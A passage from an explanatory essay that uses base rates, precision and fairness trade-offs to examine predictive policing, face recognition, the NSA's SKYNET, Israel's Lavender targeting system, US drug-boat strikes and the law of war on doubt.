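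The Markup judges the software's predictions to be slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 of the slightly larger boxes that The Markup used for matching. There were 139 robberies and assaults in 297 days, so a random box on a random shift had about one chance in 2,000 of containing one. The software was right about once in 180 predictions, which makes it about 11 times as accurate as a random pick. For burglary, it was only two or three times as accurate.

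Random selection is a weak baseline, though, because crime clusters and local officers know where. In a Seattle study that The Markup cites, half of all reported incidents happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Choosing those blocks would also capture about 11 times as many incidents as choosing the same number at random. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote that many officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's.

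Unreported crime makes the software look worse than it was. About 41% of victims of violent crime in the United States told the police in the year The Markup cites. If the same was true in the predicted boxes, the success rate for robbery and assault would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%. But an officer does not stay in a box for 12 hours. An officer who spent 20 minutes in each predicted box would be present for one reported robbery or assault in about 6,400 visits.

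Patrols can deter crime without catching anyone, so a low success rate does not prove they are useless. Saunders and colleagues describe two field experiments. In one, the software found high-risk places better than human analysts did, and crime fell, but the software's developers helped write up the results. In the other, property crime did not fall. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, and another company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a similar product.

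### A homicide model in Britain

In January 2023, Britain's Ministry of Justice began work on a model for a much rarer crime, homicide. Its Homicide Prediction Project looks for characteristics of offenders that raise their risk of killing someone. According to the ministry's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to questions about the project, it covers people who had a conviction before 2015 and a full probation risk assessment. The ministry describes it as research that will not affect any individual's treatment.

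The campaign group Statewatch, which obtained the project's documents, is less reassured. Its *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that Greater Manchester Police shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including victims and witnesses as well as suspects. The ministry expected information on mental health, addiction and self-harm to be especially useful for prediction. The two accounts of whose data the project used may both be true, since a person with a conviction can also appear in police files as a victim. But the documents also refer to the system's "future operationalisation", which is hard to reconcile with the project being only research.

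The Ministry of Justice's replies contain no accuracy figures. In *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024), less than three months before the project was due to end, the ministry said it had carried out no internal review.

Suppose the model scores 300,000 people, of whom 300 will kill someone, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector as good as setting A in the running example would flag 270 of those 300 and about 3,000 people who will not kill anyone, and it would be hard to build a detector that good. Probation officers might reasonably use a list like this to decide whom to see more often, but the list could not justify locking anyone up.

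### Why face matching does better

Live face recognition also searches for rare people. The software compares each passing face with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers if the similarity is high enough. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were true, a precision of 99.5%.

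About one face in 1,500 produced a true alert, so the targets the cameras found were nearly as rare as those in the running example. The cameras raised ten false alerts. With setting A's false positive rate of 1%, they would have raised about 30,000, and precision would have been about 6%.

Such a low rate is possible because a face match concerns a present fact, whether the man walking past the camera is the man in the photograph, and his face contains a great deal of information about that. Whether he will shoot someone next year depends on quarrels that have not started yet, which his arrest record does little to predict. An officer can also check a match within minutes by asking for identification, which is new evidence, but nobody can check a forecast of murder that way.

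A longer watchlist also gives each passer-by more chances of a false match, because the system compares their face with every face on the list. Searching the 19 million photographs in the Police National Database involves 1,900 times as many comparisons as searching a watchlist of 10,000, and it often starts from a worse picture.

Finally, the police can set a strict threshold. POST reports that some live systems require a similarity score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is not a probability, and 0.6 in one company's software may be much stricter than 0.6 in another's. Face matching can have low precision if the algorithm is poor or the threshold is unsuitable. According to the local news site SW Londoner, 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2020 were false.

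### What the 99.5% leaves out

The precision figure does not include misses. The cameras missed about 500 listed people if they recognised 80% of those who walked past, or about 3,100 if they recognised 40%. To measure misses, a force has to put volunteers on a test list and send them past the cameras.

A true alert does not mean that the person has done anything wrong that day. The 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests. The watchlist includes people who must obey court orders, such as registered sex offenders, and officers stop them to check that they are complying. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some of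 those checks may be worthwhile, but the case for them depends on who belongs on the watchlist, which cannot be decided by how accurate the camera is.

The ten false alerts seem to have done little harm. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But checking a person's identity after an alert is a safeguard only if officers are willing to believe what they find. In an earlier case, SW Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

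Results also depend heavily on who walks past the cameras. In Croydon, in south London, fixed cameras scanned more than 470,000 people in six months and led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That false-match rate is about as good as the Metropolitan Police's. The lack of arrests may mean that few wanted people passed the rail cameras, that the watchlist was unsuitable, or that the software missed people.

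Even a very accurate detector, like the one in the trial, can be a waste of money. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a London Assembly member who wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the technology, complains that the force has not published the full cost of its deployments. Without that figure, nobody can show that the deployments protect the public better than other police work would. The arrests are real benefits, and one was of a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years. But police would eventually have found some of the 962 people anyway, and the force's figures do not show how many.

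#### Essex stops its cameras

Essex Police, east of London, uses software from a different company, Corsight, and last deployed it in August 2025 before pausing its use. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* describes two independent tests. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that the system was significantly more likely to correctly recognise Black participants than those from other ethnic groups, and more likely to correctly recognise men than women. The National Physical Laboratory found a similar racial pattern, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

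Essex Police said it had paused its use of Corsight's face-matching software because of possible bias. It said it had since worked with Corsight on the software and revised its own procedures, and was now confident enough to resume. Critics had earlier complained that the force relied on tests of other forces' algorithms. Those tests could not have shown how Corsight's software would perform in Essex.

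The bias Cambridge found was in the true positive rate. A wanted Black man was more likely to be caught than a wanted white man, which could be true even if the system never stopped an innocent person. In London, the concern is about false positives. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases is a very small sample, but the result is still worrying. If 30% of the people scanned were Black, the probability of eight or more out of ten by chance alone would be about 1 in 600. If half were Black, it would be about 1 in 18.

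The software falsely matches people who resemble someone on the watchlist, so a list with many young Black men will produce more false matches among young Black men, even if the software is no worse at recognising Black faces.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The complaints about fairness in Essex and London differ, and removing one kind of inequality can create another. A well-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's claim is also true.

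Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, with 200 targets in group X and 100 in group Y. The table shows one detector's results for group X and two possible results for group Y.

| | Group X | Group Y with equal precision | Group Y with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Innocent people flagged | 120 | 60 | 135 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
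| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% | 15% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 31% |

If a flag is right half the time in both groups, an innocent member of group X is more than twice as likely as an innocent member of group Y to be flagged. If innocent people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, flags are right much less often in group Y than in group X.

Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), derived the general relationship. With b for the base rate, t for the true positive rate, f for the false positive rate and q for precision,

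f = t × (b ÷ (1 − b)) × ((1 − q) ÷ q)

If two groups have the same t and q but different base rates, f must differ between them, unless the detector makes no false alarms or finds no targets.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated in each group, that targets have the same average score in both groups, and that non-targets do too. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so b = b × x + (1 − b) × y, where b is the base rate, x is the average score for targets and y is the average score for non-targets. For any given x and y, only one base rate satisfies this equation, unless x is 1 and y is 0. Two groups with different base rates can therefore meet all three conditions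 only if the scores predict perfectly.

The conflict matters less as a detector becomes more precise. At 99.5% precision, false positive rates are tiny in every group, though one group's rate can still be several times another's. Most crime forecasts are less precise, so a police force that uses them has to decide which inequality to accept.

### Flagged for being few

A detector that looks for unusual behaviour can burden a minority even if its members offend no more than anyone else, because the detector learns what is normal from population data that come mostly from the majority.

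Suppose an anomaly detector measures how far people usually travel to buy food. People in the majority travel 10 kilometres on average, while members of a minority travel 16 because few shops sell what they eat. Distances in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, and the detector flags anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average for the whole population.

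If the minority makes up 1% of the population, the cut-off is about 15.3 kilometres, and the detector flags 64% of the minority and 0.4% of the majority. If the two groups are the same size and each group's shopping habits stay the same, the average rises, the spread widens, and the cut-off moves to about 22 kilometres. The detector then flags about 0.1% of the former minority and almost nobody in the other group. A flag is not evidence of crime in either case.

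Comparing people with their own past behaviour avoids much of this problem, but it flags people who have just moved house or changed jobs. To compare people within ethnic groups, as banks compare customers of the same type, police would have to record everyone's ethnicity, which may do more harm than the flags. The better remedy is to check whether offenders travel further for food than innocent people do, and to drop the measure if they don't.

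### One threshold or several?

The case for a single threshold is strong when scores are calibrated and a wrong flag would do the same harm to anyone. A single threshold requires the same strength of evidence against each person. It also minimizes the expected harm from errors, because people just above the threshold are equally likely to be targets whatever their group.

Raising the threshold for group X until its false positive rate fell to 6.7% would protect innocent people in that group. But police would leave alone some members of group X who were more likely to be targets than people they were stopping in group Y. Someone stopped in group Y could fairly complain that the same evidence would not have been enough to stop someone in group X. Victims of crime in group X might also complain, since offenders often live near the people they harm. Thresholds based on race could also be challenged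 in court in many countries.

The case for separate thresholds is strongest when the same score means different things in different groups. In the older face-search software that British police used on their national database, wrong matches were far more common for Black people than for white people. A similarity score just above the cut-off was therefore probably weaker evidence against a Black suspect, and a higher threshold for Black faces could have made the evidence more equal. But the software would first have had to classify every face by race, and it would have made errors in doing so. Raising the threshold for everyone is simpler but loses more correct matches. Police chiefs tried this and abandoned it within weeks when officers complained about lost leads. Better software can reduce the inequality without losing those matches.

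Unequal harm can also justify separate thresholds. If innocent members of group X already face repeated stops, one more may be twice as bad for them as a first stop is for someone in group Y. A cost ratio of 20 for group Y would then be 10 for group X, and under the expected-cost rule the probability required for a stop would be 4.8% for group Y and 9.1% for group X. A force could get much of the same benefit without using race by requiring stronger evidence before it stops anyone it has recently stopped and cleared.

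A third argument is that the measured base rates may be wrong. If police patrol group X more heavily, they record more of its offences, and a score calibrated to arrests will overstate its members' risk relative to group Y's. A higher threshold for group X would offset this only roughly, because nobody knows the size of the error. A better approach is to predict an outcome that depends less on where officers look, as Heller and colleagues did when they predicted who would be shot.

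## What do signature strikes and machine-made target lists show?

A signature strike is an attack on people chosen for their pattern of behaviour, without the attackers knowing who they are. Before 2008, American drones in Pakistan's tribal areas mostly targeted named leaders, in what officials called personality strikes. That year, President George W. Bush allowed the CIA to use signature strikes widely there. President Obama continued both kinds, and in 2012 he also permitted strikes on unidentified people in Yemen.

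The government never published its list of signatures, but officials gave reporters examples, such as armed men driving in convoy towards the Afghan border and groups gathering at suspected training camps. According to the New York Times in 2012, some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too loose, and joked that the agency would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. Men loading fertiliser onto a lorry might be bomb-makers or farmers. Where many civilians carry guns and travel in groups, these behaviours only slightly raise the odds that someone is a fighter.

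In August 2012 an American drone killed a policeman and a preacher who had denounced al-Qaeda, both relatives of Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni engineer. They had gone to meet three suspected militants who had come to the village asking for the preacher. From the air, a man meeting militants at their request looks much like one of them. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article in the Jordan Times, blames a "semi-automated targeting matrix" for the deaths. It infers this from America's heavy reliance on intercepted signals in Yemen, but there is no public evidence of what software contributed to this strike.

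### "Near certainty"

In 2013 Obama adopted a policy for strikes outside war zones that required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill any non-combatants. The policy did not define near certainty as a probability. Rules adopted under President Trump in 2017 allowed a lower standard, "reasonable certainty", for civilian men in some countries, while keeping near certainty for women and children.

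Officials can feel nearly certain and still be wrong if their evidence has a gap. In January 2015 the CIA struck an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan after what officials described as hundreds of hours of surveillance. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Pattern-of-life analysis depends on seeing people come and go, and captors keep hostages inside, so more hours of the same surveillance would probably not have revealed the two men.

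### What casualty records can show

In 2016 the US government reported that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By those figures, 2% to 5% of the dead were civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same period, at least three times the official number.

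How accurate strikes appear depends largely on how each side classifies the unidentified dead. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. The government denied in 2016 that it did this automatically. Under such a rule, almost every strike would look accurate whoever it killed, just as tax audits look successful when the tax office counts a failure to reply as proof of error. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* mentions records in which officials more candidly classified most of those killed as "unknown".

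By October 2014 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had names for 704 of the 2,379 people it believed drones had killed in Pakistan. Reports described 295 of those named as members of an armed group. That is 12% of all the dead, but it is a minimum, since a missing name doesn't show whether someone belonged to a group. The records mix intended targets with bystanders and rarely show which attacks were signature strikes, so nobody outside the government can use them to calculate how often a given signature correctly identified a member of an armed group.

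### SKYNET's seven couriers

Much better figures exist for one detector that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a leaked set of NSA slides about a search for couriers serving al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The agency scanned the records of about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, looking for phones whose movements and call patterns resembled those of the couriers' phones.

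A second set of slides from The Intercept lists behaviour that interested the analysts, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight stays, frequent changes of handset, switching the phone off often, and using it only to receive calls. Some of these habits make sense for a courier who fears surveillance, but a trader with a cheap phone and an unreliable power supply could have most of them.

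The agency had only seven known couriers. It trained the model on six, mixed the seventh courier's phone in with 100,000 phones picked at random, and checked how high the courier's phone scored. It then repeated the test, leaving out a different courier each time. The agency assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people, which is nearly true when couriers are so rare.

The table follows the ACLU's copy of the slides, with one column added for the number of false alarms among 55 million phones.

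| Method | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | False alarms among 55 million phones | Mean reciprocal rank | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million | 1/23,000 | 0.64 expected |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | 1/18,000 | not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1/9.9 | 5 |
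| Random forest, with extra training phones | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1/14 | 21 |

The two random forests differ in their training data. For the second, the agency searched its intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added mobile phones from those reports that had "interesting" travel patterns. That cut the false alarm rate from 0.18% to 0.008%. Press accounts have mixed up the two results. SiliconANGLE (2016), for example, pairs the 0.008% rate with as many as 99,000 wrongly labelled people, a figure that corresponds to the 0.18% rate.

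Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the first random forest would flag 500 couriers and 99,000 other people, a precision of 0.5%. The second would flag 500 couriers and 4,400 other people, a precision of about 10%. For half the people on the second list to be couriers, there would have to be about 8,800 couriers in Pakistan.

The rates are also uncertain. A false alarm rate of 0.008% amounts to eight phones in the sample of 100,000, so the true number of false alarms across the country could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is much less certain. If the detector found four of the seven couriers, a 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from 18% to 90%.

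#### The ranking tests

The agency also measured how high the hidden courier ranked on the list. A courier in first place scores 1, one in second 1/2 and one in tenth 1/10, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. The mean was about 1/10. One courier in second place, one in fifth and five far down the list would produce that mean, so it doesn't show that couriers typically came tenth. The false alarm rate of 0.18% implies that about 180 innocent phones scored higher than the middle courier.

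For the last test, the agency ran the detector on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the top scorers were "tasked", meaning already under surveillance. The better model had 21 in its top 500 and 6 in its top 100, the latter being 46 times as many as expected by chance. The slides describe this as "hopefully indicative" of good performance. The scores were far better than random, but 21 out of 500 is not the detector's precision, because the agency watched phones for many reasons. Some of the 21 may not have belonged to couriers, and some of the other 479 may have.

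The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His work involved travelling to meet militants, so he resembled a courier. Telling couriers from random Pakistanis is an easy test because most people stay near home, but telling them from journalists, lorry drivers and travelling salesmen would be much harder. According to the slides, the simple similarity method did much worse once the testers restricted the comparison to phones that stayed within the region.

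#### Patrick Ball's criticism

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the model. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he added that the assessment was worthless if the agency had used the same records for training and testing. The slides describe holding each courier out of the training data, which weakens this second criticism. He made a more persuasive case later to SC Magazine, calling random forests a good method but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative. Seven couriers who served the same leaders may share habits that other couriers lack, so finding one of them after training on the other six does not show that the detector would find a courier outside that group.

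Even a bad test does not prove that anyone was killed because of the list. Popular Science points out that drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than 99,000, so the government was evidently not treating every match as a target. The second set of slides includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates travel reports. The government also had a good reason to leave couriers alive, since following one had led the CIA to Osama bin Laden in 2011.

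According to Just Security, the scores were more likely one source of intelligence among several. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much weight the scores carried. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata," but he did not say that SKYNET supplied the metadata.

### Lavender's 37,000 names

The Israeli army's Lavender system is the best-documented case in which people who worked with a detector say its scores led to strikes. *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. The Guardian published their testimony at the same time, so the two reports are not independent.

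According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Before the war, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers had gathered evidence on each one. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises the Guardian's report, adds that a legal adviser used to sign off each target. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. The number of targets rose from a few dozen to tens of thousands, too many for any team to investigate in the old way.

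#### Learning from people already known

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the likely method, positive-unlabelled learning, based on a presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The builders start with a list of known militants and a much larger population whose status they don't know. The algorithm learns what distinguishes the people on the list and scores everyone else by their resemblance to them. Features that could raise a score include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though many civilians change both in a war that displaces most of the population.

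Estimating the probability that someone is a militant from their resemblance to known militants requires a guess about how many militants are missing from the list. One standard correction divides the chance that someone with a given profile is on the list by the share of all militants who are on it. If 2% of people with a certain profile are known militants, and the army thinks it knows a fifth of all militants, the corrected probability is 10%. If it actually knows half, the probability should be 4%. The correction also assumes that the known militants are typical of all militants. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the people Lavender was meant to find were probably unlike many of those it was trained on.

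A source who worked with the data scientists said the training data also included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's internal security ministry. A detector trained on their phone habits would give higher scores to other civilians with similar habits.

#### What the error rate of 10% measures

+972 Magazine reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then allowed officers to rely on the list.

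The 90% is therefore a precision. The false positive rate was much lower than 10%, since the 3,700 people wrongly marked, out of 37,000, would be about 0.16% of Gaza's residents who weren't militants. Lavender could be far more precise than SKYNET partly because its targets were far more common. If the other 33,300 people marked were militants, then militants made up at least 1.4% of Gaza's population of 2.3 million.

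A sample of several hundred keeps the random error to a few percentage points. The definition of a target is a bigger problem. The checkers looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and a police officer or a former member could count as affiliated without fighting. The checkers would also have repeated many of the detector's mistakes if they looked at the same contacts and phone records that had raised the score.

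The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said the number of names changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. He said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Superiors shouted at his team to "bring us more targets". When the definition was broad, he said, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence personnel.

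Suppose the army took its sample when the list had 25,000 names, and then lowered the threshold to reach 37,000. If 60% of the 12,000 extra people were militants, precision would fall from 90% to 80%, and the list would contain 7,300 wrong names instead of the 3,700 that officers expected. The 60% figure is invented, since nobody has reported a second sample taken after the threshold moved.

The 10% also excludes mistakes made after the nomination. The officers described a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which followed a marked person's phone and alerted them when it reached his family home. Phones change hands often in a war, and sometimes the man had left before the bomb fell. If the army got the person, the phone and the timing each right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 73% of strikes would hit the intended person.

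#### Twenty seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A woman's voice on the phone was new evidence and caught some errors, but the check could not clear an innocent man. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

One officer defended the system by saying that war leaves no time to build a case against every junior fighter, so the army had to accept some error. B., who also defended it, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grieving soldiers might have chosen worse, but a fair comparison would also include the army's earlier practice of attacking far fewer people after much closer investigation.

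#### The people in the house

Even a perfect list would have led to many civilian deaths, because the army bombed people at home. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. These were limits, so the average strike may have killed fewer.

The expected-cost rule in its simple form assumes that a correct flag does no harm. Let k be the number of bystanders a strike kills whoever the target is, and let r be how many times worse it is to leave a militant alive than to kill one civilian. A strike then has a lower expected cost than holding fire only if

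p > (1 + k) ÷ (1 + r)

If a strike would kill 15 bystanders, r must be above 15 to justify it even when the army is certain that the target is a militant, and above about 16.8 when the army is 90% certain. Improving the detector from 90% to perfect therefore lowers the required r only slightly, and far less than sparing the bystanders would.

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that more accurate weapons and lists create the conditions for many more attacks. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. After 35 days the army had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Those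 totals include buildings, some of which a separate system called the Gospel suggested, so they don't show how many attacks Lavender caused. The reported exchange does show that the prime minister wanted more targets.

### The army's denial and the later evidence

The Israeli army rejects most of this account. In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, adds that an analyst must examine each person independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. The army also says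 it assesses the expected harm to civilians for each strike individually.

The denial that any system makes predictions is hard to believe. In his 2023 presentation, months before the war, the head of data science at Unit 8200 described ranking people and setting a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or another tool that uses the same technology. Three people familiar with the army's systems told the Washington Post that Lavender scored people on their likelihood of being militants, according to the Jerusalem Post.

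The 10% rate and the 20-second checks come from anonymous officers and have much less outside support. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

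Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the army is describing its procedures, while the officers are describing what they did under pressure. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. The army reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would leave each about 17 minutes per target. A former military lawyer replied in the comments that many targets don't need a lawyer's review, and that readers should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution. The first point weakens Elliott's calculation but doesn't explain what other review took place.

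In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database of more than 47,000 named fighters. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about one in six of the dead. The army disputed the figures, and some of the other dead were surely fighters the army had not identified. The ratio covers the whole war and every kind of attack, so it does not measure Lavender's precision.

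In the documentary *‘NAZA’*, named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, Abraham and Szor (2026) argue that the killing of civilians was calculated. The film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel as well as earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). With so many witnesses, it is harder to dismiss the original six as a disgruntled few, but the army has still published no test results, thresholds or logs that could show whether the numbers are right.

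### Drug boats and a school in Iran

Attacks on unidentified people don't require a detector. Since 2 September 2025, the US military has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. By the end of 2025 it had struck about 35 boats and killed at least 115 people, and the campaign continued in 2026. The government has released videos of explosions but very little evidence about the cargoes or crews, and it has not explained how it selects the boats.

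After a briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs said that, according to Pentagon officials, the military did not need to identify the people on a boat before striking it, only to connect the boat with a group the government had designated as terrorist. Associated Press reporters later traced several of the dead to villages in Venezuela. They found that the men had been smuggling drugs, but that most were on their first or second trip. The men included a fisherman and a struggling bus driver. The military was right about these men if a target is anyone on a drug boat, but mostly wrong if a target is a leader or fighter in a terrorist group. After another strike left two survivors, the United States sent them home instead of prosecuting them, and Ecuador released its citizen for lack of evidence of a crime.

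The Coast Guard has searched suspected drug boats for decades, so it has evidence of whether they carried drugs, which a missile would destroy. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who opposes the strikes, cites Coast Guard figures that he says show about a quarter of the boats it boarded carried no drugs. If the same were true of the 35 boats, about nine had no drugs on board. The true share of innocent boats could be lower, because the military may select boats more carefully than the Coast Guard does and some crews throw their cargo overboard before a search. But precision of 75% is very poor for strikes that kill the crew, even though it is good for boarding, where a mistake causes a few hours' delay.

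President Trump has defended the strikes by saying that each one saves 25,000 American lives. If that were true, and a typical boat carried about three people, the expected-cost rule would justify sinking any boat with more than about a 1 in 7,600 chance of carrying drugs, a threshold low enough to include almost any boat. The estimate cannot be right, because sinking 35 boats would have saved 875,000 lives, while drug overdoses of every kind killed about 80,000 people in the United States in 2024.

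People can also blame software for errors it did not cause. On 28 February 2026, American forces struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Much early coverage focused on whether the chatbot Claude was responsible. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting, and blames choices people had made over many years.

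### The law on doubt

The law of war allows armies to attack enemy fighters, but civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers who are unsure of someone's status to treat them as a civilian. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty, though both accept that they must distinguish fighters from civilians.

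Governments disagree about how much doubt is enough to forbid an attack. Read literally, the rule would forbid almost every attack, because some doubt nearly always remains. When the United Kingdom joined the treaty, it declared that the rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after a proper assessment. The International Committee of the Red Cross, as Just Security quotes it, accepts that an attacker must assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". It also notes that states have hardly addressed doubt in wars against armed groups, the kind of war in which signature strikes and Lavender appeared.

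Until July 2023, the US Defense Department rejected any legal presumption of civilian status because it might demand more certainty than war allows. The Department's manual required only a decision in good faith on the information available. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. This puts the burden on the attacker, but the manual still does not state how strong the information must be. Israel's Supreme Court set a stricter standard in a 2006 case on targeted killings, requiring thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities.

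None of these standards contains a number. Adding one is risky because officers might treat a published minimum of, say, 90% as permission to strike. But without a number, two officers can both claim to be "reasonably certain" when one means 95% and the other 60%, and nobody can check either claim against results.

Using probabilities to identify targets is not obviously unlawful in itself. Just Security sees no inherent legal difference between a score from phone records and a tip from an informant, who may also be wrong. But an informant usually reports something about a particular person, such as having seen him fire a rocket, whereas a score measures how closely he resembles people who did. Human Rights Watch objects that such scores create a presumption that someone is a target, when the law presumes the opposite. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026),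 Woodcock and Rehak conclude that Lavender's use leads to systematic violations of the law. Their conclusion depends partly on the officers' account being true, because scores would raise far fewer legal problems if analysts used them only to decide whom to investigate.

A precision of 90% over the whole list does not resolve the doubt about any one person on it. Some people may have scored near 100 on strong evidence, while others barely passed the threshold because they had a relative's old phone. The presumption of civilian status protects each person separately, so an army cannot justify attacking someone whose status is in doubt by pointing to nine others it identified correctly.

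Just Security points out that belonging to a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target. A courier for al-Qaeda might be one, depending on what he carried and for whom, but a civil defence worker on Hamas's payroll is not. With the drug boats, the first question is whether there is an armed conflict at all. The US government says it is in one with the cartels, but most independent legal experts who have commented disagree. If the experts are right, the men aboard were criminal suspects, and the law allowed the military to kill them only to stop an imminent threat to life.

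The Protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, however sure they already are. An army that is 90% sure must still check further if it has the time and means. Spending an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would have taken 200 analysts about 185 hours each, or roughly five working weeks. Such a delay would be far too long if the target were about to launch a rocket, but it is much harder to call the check unfeasible for a junior operative whom the army planned to bomb while he slept at home with his family.

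## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

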